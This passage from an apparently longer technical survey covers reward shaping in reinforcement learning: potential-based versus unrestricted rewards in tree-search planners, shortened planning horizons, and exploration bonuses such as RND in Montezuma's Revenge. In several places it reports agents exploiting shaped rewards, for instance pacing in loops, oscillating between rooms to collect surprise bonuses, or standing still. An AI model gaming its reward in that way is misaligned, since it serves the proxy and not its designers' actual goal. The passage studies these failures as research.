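The two values differ only by L(s₀). Every branch starts from the agent's current state s₀, so subtracting L(s₀) doesn't affect which branch is best. The same holds further down the tree, where the planner compares the actions available in one state and that state's potential is subtracted from the value of each.

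Sorg and colleagues point out that the result concerns the values of branches and doesn't guarantee that every approximate planner will behave identically with both methods. A planner that compared branches from different states, perhaps to decide which to extend, might behave differently. Each of the three planners they study behaves the same with both methods.

### Two routes with the same ends

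Suppose two routes lead from square A to square D in two steps, one through B and the other through C, with no objective reward along either. Any potential Φ adds γ²Φ(D) − Φ(A) to both routes, so it can't make the agent prefer one over the other. An unrestricted reward of −1 for entering B can make the agent prefer the route through C, because the route through B is then worth −1 and the route through C is still worth 0.

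Sorg and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that unrestricted rewards can express every preference that potentials can, and some that potentials can't. A designer who can choose any reward therefore gains nothing by also adding a leaf score.

A planner that calculated correctly would gain nothing from preferring one of the two routes, since they earn the same. The preference helps only if the planner misjudges one of them, for example by underestimating the risk of falling into a pit next to B. How much unrestricted rewards help therefore depends on where in the tree the planner makes its mistakes.

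### Three planners and their errors

The simplest of the three planners considers every possible next state with its correct probability and is limited only by its depth. If its leaves are scored with the true optimal value function, each score is exactly the expected return from that state on, and by Bellman's equation every value higher in the tree is exact too. No unrestricted reward can improve on that. A designer who knew the optimal value function would need a tree only one level deep, but in practice the leaf score is a guess.

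Even a roughly chosen potential can help when an agent's only limitation is search depth. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues tested potentials on an agent that inspects rocks of unknown quality on a grid. It earns 10 for collecting a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for collecting a bad rock. The agent tracks its beliefs about the rocks and searches a complete tree of its possible future beliefs. When the tree was shallow, the agent tended to take the certain 10 for leaving and abandon rocks that it could have checked and collected. A potential that favoured becoming sure about every rock before leaving greatly raised its objective return. Two other potentials also helped at the shallowest depths, and none of the three did significantly worse than no shaping at any depth.

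A complete tree is impractical when actions have many possible outcomes. Sparse Sampling, the second planner, draws only C next states for each action from the model. An agent walking past a pit might have a 10 per cent chance of slipping into it. With C = 2, the chance that neither sample includes a fall is 0.9² = 0.81, so the walk usually appears safe in the tree. Otherwise, the estimated risk is 50 per cent or, rarely, 100 per cent.

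These errors don't cancel out, because the planner picks the highest estimate at every level. If two actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the higher estimate will be 0.75 on average. A deeper tree has more levels where this overestimate can occur.

A potential-based reward can do little about this. The designer could lower the potential of the squares next to the pit, but the agent would regain the lost reward when it moved on, as it does after leaving the squares next to the lava. An unrestricted reward can penalize the agent for walking past the pit on every branch, whether or not the samples include a fall.

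Even a sparsely sampled tree grows exponentially with depth. The third planner, UCT, avoids this by sampling N separate paths of length H. In state s at depth d, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a, d) + c √( log n(s, d) / n(s, a, d) )

Here Q is the average return of the earlier paths that included this action at this point, n is the number of earlier visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that UCT has rarely tried. It guides the search but isn't a reward, because the agent ignores it when choosing a move after the search.

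Sorg and colleagues identify another error in UCT, which they call search-control bias. The average Q includes early paths, on which the planner had not yet found the good follow-up moves. Suppose a move leads to a square with four exits, one to a goal worth 1 and three into pits worth 0. The move is worth 1 with best play, but after UCT has tried each exit once, the average is 0.25, and a safe alternative worth 0.5 looks better. With unlimited paths, the estimates converge to those of the first planner, but with a hundred they may still be far off.

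### The maze experiments

Sorg and colleagues built Marble Maze, an environment where these errors reduce the agent's reward. It is a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits, and the start and goal are in opposite corners. Each run uses a new maze drawn at random from all solvable ones. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and falling into a pit earns 0, and both return the agent to the start. The agent learns its model of the maze by counting the outcomes of each action.

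| | Sparse Sampling | UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 2 next states per action | 100 paths |
| Moves that slip sideways | 20 per cent | None |
| Depths tested | 1 to 4 | 1 to 15 |
| Runs averaged per learning curve | 100 | 50 |

Moves never slip in the UCT experiment, which removes the error from sampling outcomes and leaves the search-control bias.

The unrestricted reward was a table with a number for each combination of square, action and next square. The potential was a table with one number per square. Both started equivalent to the objective reward, and a gradient method adjusted each table during the agent's life to increase the objective return. Sorg and colleagues also tried two other potentials: the value estimates from Sarsa (a relative of Q-learning) and the true optimal value function.

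With Sparse Sampling, the unrestricted rewards beat both kinds of learned potential at every tree depth, and by the end of about 120,000 steps they had brought the agent close to optimal behaviour at each one. The Sarsa potentials came second, and the potentials tuned by the gradient method came last. With UCT, the unrestricted rewards also led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth tested.

But the two tables differ greatly in size. On an open square away from the edge, each of the four moves in the slippery maze has three possible outcomes, so the unrestricted table holds 12 numbers for that square and the potential holds one. Twelve numbers per square are enough to store a complete policy, since a penalty on every wrong move will steer any of these planners. The unrestricted table may therefore encode the route through the maze, with the tree contributing little. The result shows that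 unrestricted rewards can compensate for errors inside the tree, but not that they can do so with a small table. The maze is also small enough to solve exactly, which is how Sorg and colleagues obtained the optimal value function.

### True values in a deeper tree

The optimal value function helped less as the tree grew deeper. With Sparse Sampling, an agent that had the true values at its leaves did better with a tree of depth one than depth three. By contrast, agents that planned with the objective reward alone improved with depth.

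A deeper tree covers more of the objective reward, but each added layer brings more sampling error. The extra coverage matters more than the error when there is no leaf score, but when leaf scores are perfect, extra depth only adds error. Sorg and colleagues conclude that the best depth falls as the leaf score becomes more accurate.

UCT showed the same trend between depths 5 and 15. At depth 5, a potential tuned by the gradient method even outperformed the optimal value function. That function gives the return of a perfect agent, whereas UCT's estimates contain errors that a deliberately distorted potential can partly offset. The best potential therefore depends on the planner too, although the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not depend on it.

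The deeper tree is also a poor use of computation when the leaf values are good. With four actions and two samples per action, a tree of depth three has 8³ = 512 leaves. With the same number of leaves, a tree of depth one could sample each action 128 times, which would remove most of the sampling error. Sorg and colleagues always used two samples per action, so they didn't test this alternative. A designer with accurate values and control over the planner might not need an unrestricted reward. The advantage of an unrestricted reward is clearer when the leaf values are too rough for a shallow tree.

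Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found a more extreme case, in which UCT makes worse decisions the more it searches. Researchers had known of this effect in other game-playing searches since the 1980s. Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss. In the harshest, a player in a winning position has only one move that keeps the win. They proved that with a budget of N positions, UCT shows this effect whenever its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even if it has a perfect score for every position.

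For N = 100, that constant is about 330, while Sorg and colleagues used 1. A constant that large makes UCT search good and bad moves almost equally. Deep in the tree, the proportion of wins is then nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so UCT can no longer distinguish the moves by their averages. The theorem provides little information about UCT with ordinary settings, but Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect experimentally in a range of games from the same family.

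### The same 64 numbers in Othello

Sorg's thesis adds an experiment in Othello that avoids the problem of unequal tables. Two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and the one with more pieces at the end wins. The game has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, too many to solve exactly. Black earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

Sorg gave each of the 64 squares a weight and defined the score of a position as the total weight of Black's squares minus the total weight of White's. The potential-based reward for a move was the score after the move minus the score before it. The unrestricted reward was the score after the move. Both rewards had the same 64 adjustable weights and differed only in whether the earlier score was subtracted.

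If a corner has a weight of 0.1 and Black holds it for the last ten moves of a branch, the potential-based reward adds 0.1 in total and the unrestricted reward adds 1. The unrestricted reward counts every position in the branch, while the potential-based reward depends only on the last one. Leaving out the subtraction made the bicycle ride in circles, but an Othello game can't last more than 60 moves, so Black has no loop to exploit.

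Black and White both planned with UCT, using 100 paths per move. White planned with the objective reward throughout, while Black's weights changed over 50,000 games. For comparison, Sorg took leaf scores from a program that had played a million games against itself and from a Sarsa learner.

At depth 2, the unrestricted reward had no advantage over the leaf scores. Sorg expected this because a two-move branch leaves little room for different paths between its start and its end. At depth 16, about a quarter of a game, the unrestricted reward beat every leaf score. At depth 32, the best unrestricted reward and the best leaf score were statistically tied. Sorg suspects that 100 paths are too few for either method to overcome the errors in branches this long, and expects the difference to return with more paths.

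In the thesis, unrestricted rewards clearly won one of three attempts, at a depth where its theory predicts a win. This is better evidence than the maze provides, because the number of weights was the same. However, each depth had only one opponent, and the opponents were weak. The White player at depth 2 moved at random until the game was nearly over. Against that player, Black scored about 0.94 with the unrestricted reward at depth 16 and 0.88 with the self-play leaf score at depth 2, but this comparison changes both the depth and the reward.

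With the Sarsa leaf scores, Black improved at first and then declined at depths 16 and 32, while the scores tuned by the gradient method kept improving. Sarsa adjusts the weights to predict returns, and Sorg conjectures that its early success was luck, because the method doesn't test whether a better prediction makes this planner play better.

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested unrestricted rewards on 25 Atari games. A neural network computed a reward bonus from the last four screens, and UCT planned with 100 paths of 100 frames each. The bonus raised the score significantly in 18 games, and more than tenfold in four of them, including Breakout. Planning time rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The paper compares planning with the bonus to planning on the game score alone, so these results don't show whether a learned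 leaf score would have worked as well.

### A gradual depth limit

An agent can also be short-sighted without a fixed depth. Designers often let an agent learn or plan with a smaller discount factor than the one they use to evaluate it, because distant rewards are hard to estimate. Suppose the designer's discount factor is γ and the agent's is λγ, with λ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value for the designer and 5 per cent for the agent.

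Potential-based shaping then no longer leaves the optimal policy alone. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, show this by splitting the shaped reward into two parts:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) ] + [ λγΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

The second bracket is a potential-based reward for the discount λγ, so by the policy-invariance theorem it does not change the optimal policy of an agent that uses this discount. The agent therefore has the same optimal policy as if its reward were r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′). This reward adds a bonus for entering states with a high potential, and the bonus is never subtracted later.

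The result is a tree search with a random depth. Suppose a planner flips a biased coin after each step, stops with probability 1 − λ, and adds Φ as a leaf score wherever it stops. The chance that it is still going after t steps is λᵗ, so the expected value of a path is

Σ_t (λγ)ᵗ [ r_t + (1 − λ)γΦ(s_{t+1}) ]

This is the return from the first bracket with discount factor λγ. The planner always stops after one step when λ = 0. When λ = 1, it never stops and the potential disappears.

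In the corridor, suppose γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.4, so the robot's discount is 0.36. Without a potential, going right from square 2 is worth 0.36² × 1 = 0.13, so the robot steps left for 0.2 instead. With the optimal values as potentials, the first step right earns 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.486 and the second earns 0.54 × 1 = 0.54. The whole walk is then worth 0.486 + 0.36 × 0.54 + 0.13 × 1 = 0.81, the same as its value for the designer.

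The designer could restore policy invariance by using the robot's own discount in the shaping reward, λγΦ(s′) − Φ(s). But this would preserve the policy that is optimal at a discount of 0.36, which is to step left.

The robot's behavior now depends on how good the designer's guess is. One designer confused the two ends of the corridor and assigned potentials of 3, 2 and 1, which did no lasting harm with the full discount. With λ = 0.4, walking to the goal is worth 1.40 to the robot and pacing between squares 2 and 3 forever is worth 1.91, so it paces, like the bicycle. It still paces with λ = 0.9, but walks to the goal with λ = 0.95.

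### Short-sightedness against estimation error

A shorter horizon is worth this risk if it saves the agent from larger errors elsewhere. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates its model from limited data and then plans in it exactly. They proved a bound on how much it loses by planning with a discount γ′ when the designer's discount is γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

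(γ − γ′) R_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ′)²) √( (1/2n) log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) )

R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one transition function, given the known rewards and the discount γ′.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and it disappears when γ′ equals γ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ′, partly because the number of candidate policies, |Π|, also grows. When γ′ = 0, only immediate reward matters, so there is one candidate policy, barring ties. When γ′ is close to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S| − 2), which for ten states and two actions is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, an agent with little data is more likely to pick a bad policy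 that happens to look good in its model.

The bound is too loose to help choose a discount. For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, and no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran experiments on 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agent had between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, and the designer's discount was 0.99. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated this pattern.

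These environments suit a short-sighted agent because every state and action has its own random reward, so there is always something to gain nearby. In the corridor, a discount of 0.4 sends the robot the wrong way. But Jiang and colleagues also found the trade-off in a harder problem, when they ran UCT on a version of the task with rocks. An intermediate depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of paths rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports that short horizons may be especially useful for agents that can't observe the whole state.

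A potential can reduce the cost of short-sightedness by supplying an estimate of the rewards the agent neglects. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss into a bias, which comes from trusting the potential, and a remainder, which comes from solving the short-sighted problem imperfectly. The bias is zero for every λ if the potential equals the optimal value function, give or take a constant. If the potential is off by at most ε, they prove that the bias is at most

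ε (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 35ε, so small errors in the potential can add up to a large loss.

A potential can be useful even if its values are very inaccurate, as long as it ranks the states well. Cheng and colleagues tested two potentials, with λ = 0.5, on an agent that walks along a chain of ten states with a large reward far away in one direction and a smaller one nearby in the other. One potential was the value function of a short-sighted policy that takes the nearby reward, and the other was the value function of random movement. Random movement earns less from the starting state, but its values rise in the same direction as the optimal ones, and only the potential based on it led the agent to the optimal policy.

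They then compared their method, which uses the reward in the first bracket and the smaller discount, with ordinary potential-based shaping at the full discount. In one task, a simulated arm receives −1 per step until it reaches a target. The potential was based on −100 times the distance to the target. The arm learned quickly using their method with λ = 0.5, which cut the discount from 0.9 to 0.45, but struggled with ordinary shaping or no shaping. Their method also sped up learning on four simulated tasks in which robots hop, run, walk or swim, though the gain was small for the runner and the swimmer may have settled on a worse policy. In these four tasks, the potentials came from about 500,000 recorded steps, and ordinary shaping did worse than no shaping.

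The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary shaping. Cheng and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task but took the other settings from the learner without shaping. They acknowledge that the algorithm is sensitive to the scale of its rewards, which shaping changes. In the arm task, an arm that stays still at a distance of 0.2 from the target earns a shaping reward of about 2 per step, twice the penalty for not having arrived. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential can make a large difference in such cases, but Cheng and colleagues didn't try this.

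The method allows λ to rise towards 1 during training, which would gradually return the agent to the designer's problem. But in the arm task and two of the other four tasks, the best schedule kept λ practically constant. For the hopping robot, values above 0.98 reduced performance. At least within the length of these experiments, the agents did best with a reward that permanently changed what they aimed for.

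*Reward Tweaking* (2020) uses unrestricted rewards to address the same limitation. Its method learns a new reward under which an agent with a small discount collects as much undiscounted objective reward as possible. In one experiment, the learner failed with any discount above 0.99, even though the task had a finite length. At 0.99, the learned reward raised its average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. With smaller discounts, a good reward was harder to learn and results varied more across the five training runs.

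## Exploration bonuses in video games: attempts to make them policy-invariant

In the marble maze, the agent reached the goal often enough for its designers to measure which rewards helped. In other tasks, an agent has almost nothing to learn from at first. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and opens doors in rooms full of deadly obstacles, and some rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. An agent that acts at random finds the first key about once every few hundred thousand steps. Designers often add an exploration bonus for such tasks, which is extra reward for states or actions that are new, rare or poorly predicted.

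### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

The simplest bonus counts visits, for example by paying 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times. This doesn't work directly in a video game, where most screens appear only once. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks instead. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained on the screens the agent has seen to predict those numbers. The bonus, known as RND, is the prediction error, which is high for screens unlike those the agent has seen and falls as they become familiar.

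With this bonus added to the game score, an agent trained with PPO averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human player. In Venture, the agent averaged 1,859 points with the bonus and none without it. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! the agent scored no points with or without it.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and some reached 6,700 points in their best games. But they didn't score consistently, because the bonus didn't reward them for repeating anything that had become familiar.

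### Back and forth between two rooms

An exploration bonus doesn't always fade with experience. Burda and colleagues tested a second bonus, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next screen. In their version of Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent near the edge of a room therefore can't know whether its next step will take it into the next room, however much experience it has. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms, collecting the bonus each time its prediction failed. It averaged 400 points, less than a sixth of what the agent without a bonus scored.

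Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that is rewarded for surprise and finds a television showing static. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) recreates it in a small environment with episodes of eight steps. When the weight on the bonus was 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably ended up watching the TV instead of collecting the reward. But in a maze experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with a TV learned much more slowly but sometimes still came to reach the goal consistently.

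Counting visits doesn't solve the problem either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can inspect something useful or keep a random display running. Inspection produces at most two informative observations, while the display keeps producing varied ones, so over a long enough period the display earns a larger total count-based bonus.

RND avoids the noisy-TV problem because its first network always outputs the same numbers for the same screen. But Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often interacted with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous situations stay unfamiliar because they are hard to get into.

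Some newer bonuses, such as E3B and NovelD, are designed to persist throughout training. They reward novelty within an episode and reset when the next one begins. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that neither is potential-based, so both may change the optimal policy.

### Turning advice into a potential

If a potential could reproduce the bonus, the designer would get the exploration and keep policy invariance. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to do this for any reward function R†, such as an expert's advice about which actions to take. The agent learns a second table of action values, Φ(s, a), as if its reward were −R†. It then receives the shaping reward

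F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

where Φₜ is the second table at step t. Once this table has converged, Bellman's equation says that Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranging the equation shows that F is equal to R† on average, so the agent receives the advice in potential-based form.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The advice was a reward of 1 for every step right or down. When they added it directly, the agent got worse over 100 episodes because it discovered a loop, as the bicycle-riding agent had. With the converted advice, it learned much faster than an agent without advice.

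If a potential depends on actions, the agent has to add it back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the table's initial values matter for this correction, so a designer who starts the table at zero can leave the correction out. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, proved this wrong. The shaping rewards from step t onwards telescope to −Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the current table, so the initial table gives the right correction only for the agent's first action.

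An agent that doesn't add Φ back ends up ranking actions by their objective value minus Φ. Since Φ is the value of −R†, this equals the objective value plus the value of following the advice, just as if the designer had added R† directly. The 2015 experiments didn't expose the flaw because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a 2-by-2 grid and an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but it did when they added the current Φ back.

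The corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Φ starts at zero and becomes more negative for advised actions as the agent learns the advice. Suppose an advised action's potential was −1, which raised the action's value in the main table by 1, and the potential then fell to −2 before that value was updated. Adding the current potential lowers the action's score by 2, so the agent rates the action 1 too low.

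### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues then dropped the potential altogether. Their next agent learns one table, Q, from the objective reward alone, and another, Φ, from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent acts on the objective reward alone, so bad advice can't change the policy it converges to. This agent learned faster than one without advice on the 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from the bad advice on the small grid.

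The best speed of fading still depends on how good the advice is. On the small grid, the best C was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Behboudian and colleagues found these values by trying several. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice has no such guide for choosing C. The method also needs enough training time after the fade for the agent to learn the task without help.

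### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert exploration bonuses in a different way. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1, the agent receives its bonus F as usual on every step but the last. On the last step, it receives

− Σₙ Fₙ / γ^(N−1−n)

where the sum covers all the earlier steps. This charge cancels the whole discounted total of the bonuses. At any point in the episode, the bonuses still to come will cancel against their own share of the charge. What is left is the charge for bonuses the agent has already collected, which no later action can change, so the optimal policy stays the same. The proof requires that each bonus doesn't depend on later actions, which is true of visit counts and RND.

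An agent that understood the penalty would ignore the bonus. Forbes and colleagues rely on the penalty coming so late that the agent takes a long time to learn about it. Until then, the bonus can still lead the agent to new places. Designers usually want shaping to shorten such delays.

A large penalty at the end can also lead the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus before applying the final penalty. The expected bonus is then zero at every step, including the last.

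Both versions were tested in DoorKey, a small MiniGrid task in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to a position during the current episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, a first visit earns 0.025, while each step of delay reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, so detours to new positions often increase the agent's total return. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, a first visit earns 0.005 and a step of delay reduces the goal reward by up to 0.01, so the bonus rarely changes the best route.

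The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. An episode can last at most 640 steps.

| Reward | Weak bonus (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) | Strong bonus (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Bonus with final charge | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| Average subtracted, then final charge | 36.4 | 51.2 |

In the harder setting on the right, the agent learned the task only with the ordinary bonus or the version with the average subtracted. Subtracting the average let the agent converge in 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus, and find shorter routes. In the easier setting, the agent converged slightly more slowly with this version than with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that when a task is simple, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it has solved the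 task.

The method was also tested in cliff walking, where an agent must reach a goal at the far end of a cliff without falling off. With RND, a Q-learning agent kept exploring and never reached the goal. With the average subtracted and the final correction added, it did as well as an agent without a bonus. This shows that the conversion can prevent harm, but the task was too easy for a bonus to be useful. On a longer cliff, the converted bonus gave a significantly higher return than no bonus, although none of the agents found a stable route.

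### Cancelling sooner

The final penalty that offsets an exploration bonus has to grow with the delay between them, because the agent discounts the penalty. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 100-step episode requires a final penalty of about 2.7. If the episode lasts 4,500 steps, the penalty is more than 10¹⁹.

A follow-up paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalises the method so that the agent can repay each bonus earlier. If it repays after D steps, its reward is

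Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γᴰ

with any remaining bonuses repaid at the end of the episode. When D is 0, the repayment cancels the bonus at once and the agent receives nothing. When D is at least as long as the episode, the method is the same as the final charge.

With D = 1, the agent receives each bonus minus a slightly enlarged copy of the previous one. Apart from a constant factor, this is the potential-based recency bonus that might have worked for the foraging bird. The bird would never foresee the deduction, but a learning agent experiences it on the next step and can soon learn to expect it.

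### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, gave up the requirement that the bonuses cancel. Their method, ADOPS, uses separate estimates of the future game score and the future bonuses. V_E and V_I are the expected returns from each under the agent's current policy, and Q_E is the expected return in game score if the agent takes a particular action first. ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

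F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε) if Q_E < V_E

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F) if Q_E ≥ V_E

Here ε is a tiny positive number. The first line applies to actions that would lower the expected game score. If the bonus makes such an action look at least as good as the current policy, ADOPS reduces the bonus until it no longer does. The second line applies to all other actions. If the bonus would make one of them look worse than the current policy, ADOPS raises the bonus.

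Suppose the current policy is worth 1 in game score and 0.5 in bonuses, for a total of 1.5. Jumping over a skull would lower the expected game score to 0.8, but the agent would earn a bonus of 0.6 now and 0.3 later, for a total of 1.7. ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.2, which brings the total just below 1.5. If the jump lowered the expected game score to 0.5 instead, the total would be 1.4, and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged because the agent would already prefer not to jump.

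The total bonus can now depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. Skalse and colleagues described this wider freedom, but ADOPS relies on the agent's own estimates instead of the designer's knowledge of the environment. The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies assumes that these estimates are exact for the current policy, and that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing a single action.

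Because the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that starts with the ordinary bonus and phases in the correction until it is fully applied at the end of training.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

The earlier conversions had succeeded only on fairly simple tasks. Forbes and colleagues compared them with ADOPS in Montezuma's Revenge, using PPO and the RND bonus. They report learning curves and significance tests rather than a table of final scores.

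| Treatment of the RND bonus | Training runs | Game score compared with ordinary RND |
|---|---|---|
| Final charge | 1 per version | Always zero |
| Repayment after one step | 10 per version | Lower (p = 0.031, or 0.009 with the average subtracted) |
| Fading to zero by halfway | 20 | Good at first, then lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, but no significant difference reported |
| ADOPS, phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

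The potential-based versions lost performance. With the final penalty, the agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, and they observed rewards with a magnitude of around 10¹⁹. They ran each version only once, but with rewards that large, more runs would probably have failed in the same way.

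Subtracting the bonus sooner avoids these enormous penalties. In single runs with different delays, shorter delays consistently did better, so Forbes and colleagues used a delay of one step for the main comparison. That agent learned to score, but still did worse than with ordinary RND. They argue that the bonus loses much of its useful information when no action can change its total. The short delay may also contribute, since an agent that loses each bonus one step later has little time to be misled into exploring.

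With the fading bonus, the agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. It seems to have needed the bonus to keep scoring, much as the foraging birds needed theirs. However, Behboudian and colleagues had proposed a somewhat different method. Their agent learned the values of the objective reward separately and used the advice only when choosing actions, whereas here the fading bonus was part of the reward that trained the policy.

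The results for ADOPS are encouraging but not strong. All three versions that Forbes and colleagues tested clearly beat fading, but the advantage of the best one, the phased-in version, over ordinary RND is only just significant. Ordinary RND also used the standard bonus weight of 1, which may be too high. Both the fading agent's early success and the third version of ADOPS, which started with half the weight and learned faster than the others, suggest this. A comparison with ordinary RND at a lower weight would show how much of the gain comes from the correction.

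These results are consistent with the proofs, which don't determine the policy an agent has when training stops. In Montezuma's Revenge, the final deduction leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged but produces an agent that stands still. Ordinary RND has no such guarantee, yet it beat every potential-based version. Even its agents are far from optimal. Finishing the first level requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them immediately for quick points, and the agents trained by Burda and colleagues rarely managed this.

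### Letting the task reward set the weight

A designer who cares mainly about the final score can adjust the bonus according to its effect on that score. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) look for the policy with the highest combined reward (game score plus bonus) among those that earn the highest possible game score. Any policy that meets this condition exactly is optimal for the game, even if the combined reward isn't policy-invariant.

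Nobody knows the highest possible score in advance, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the game score alone, for comparison. The main policy receives the bonus plus 1 + α times the game score. From time to time, the algorithm adjusts α:

α ← α − β [ J_E(main) − J_E(comparison) ]

J_E is a policy's expected return in game score, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The weight α rises when the main policy scores less than the comparison policy, because the bonus is probably distracting it, and falls when the main policy scores more. A higher α gives the game score more weight relative to the bonus.

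In practice, the guarantee does not hold, because the comparison policy is an imperfect learner. To save data, the method also estimates each policy's return partly from the other's experience, which works only if the two policies behave similarly.

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. With RND, the agent went to the dots and did worse than an agent without a bonus. With the adjustable weight, the agent did better than both. α fell for about the first half a million steps as the agent explored, then rose again once the agent had found the reward.

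They then tested 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game for each method. An agent with ordinary RND had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring one trained on the game score alone, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. An agent with the adjustable weight had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring the agent trained on the game score alone, and a 59 per cent chance of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule.

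This improvement didn't seem to lower scores in the games where exploration is hard. In the games where ordinary RND beats no bonus, the adjustable weight averaged 436 times the score without a bonus, and ordinary RND averaged 385 times. But the margins of error run from about 100 to more than 750, so we can't tell from these games which method is better. The fading bonus averaged 384 times on the same games, with no sign of the collapse that Forbes and colleagues later saw. This may be because Chen and colleagues let the weight fall to a preset minimum, which doesn't have to be zero.

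No single weight for ordinary RND worked well across the games studied closely. In James Bond, which researchers regard as easy to explore, a large bonus did better than a small one. Changing the weight on a fixed schedule has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' method gradually shifted weight towards the game score in most games, but towards the bonus in some. In Carnival, the agent's score jumped near the end of training, as the bonus gained weight.

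The method has its own settings, including the initial α and the step size β. Chen and colleagues used the same values for all 61 games. When they kept those values but replaced RND with a bonus for prediction errors, the gains were less consistent. They suspect that either the prediction-error bonus is worse or the settings must be retuned for each kind of bonus.

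## The hungry and thirsty agent: rewards fitted to one learner

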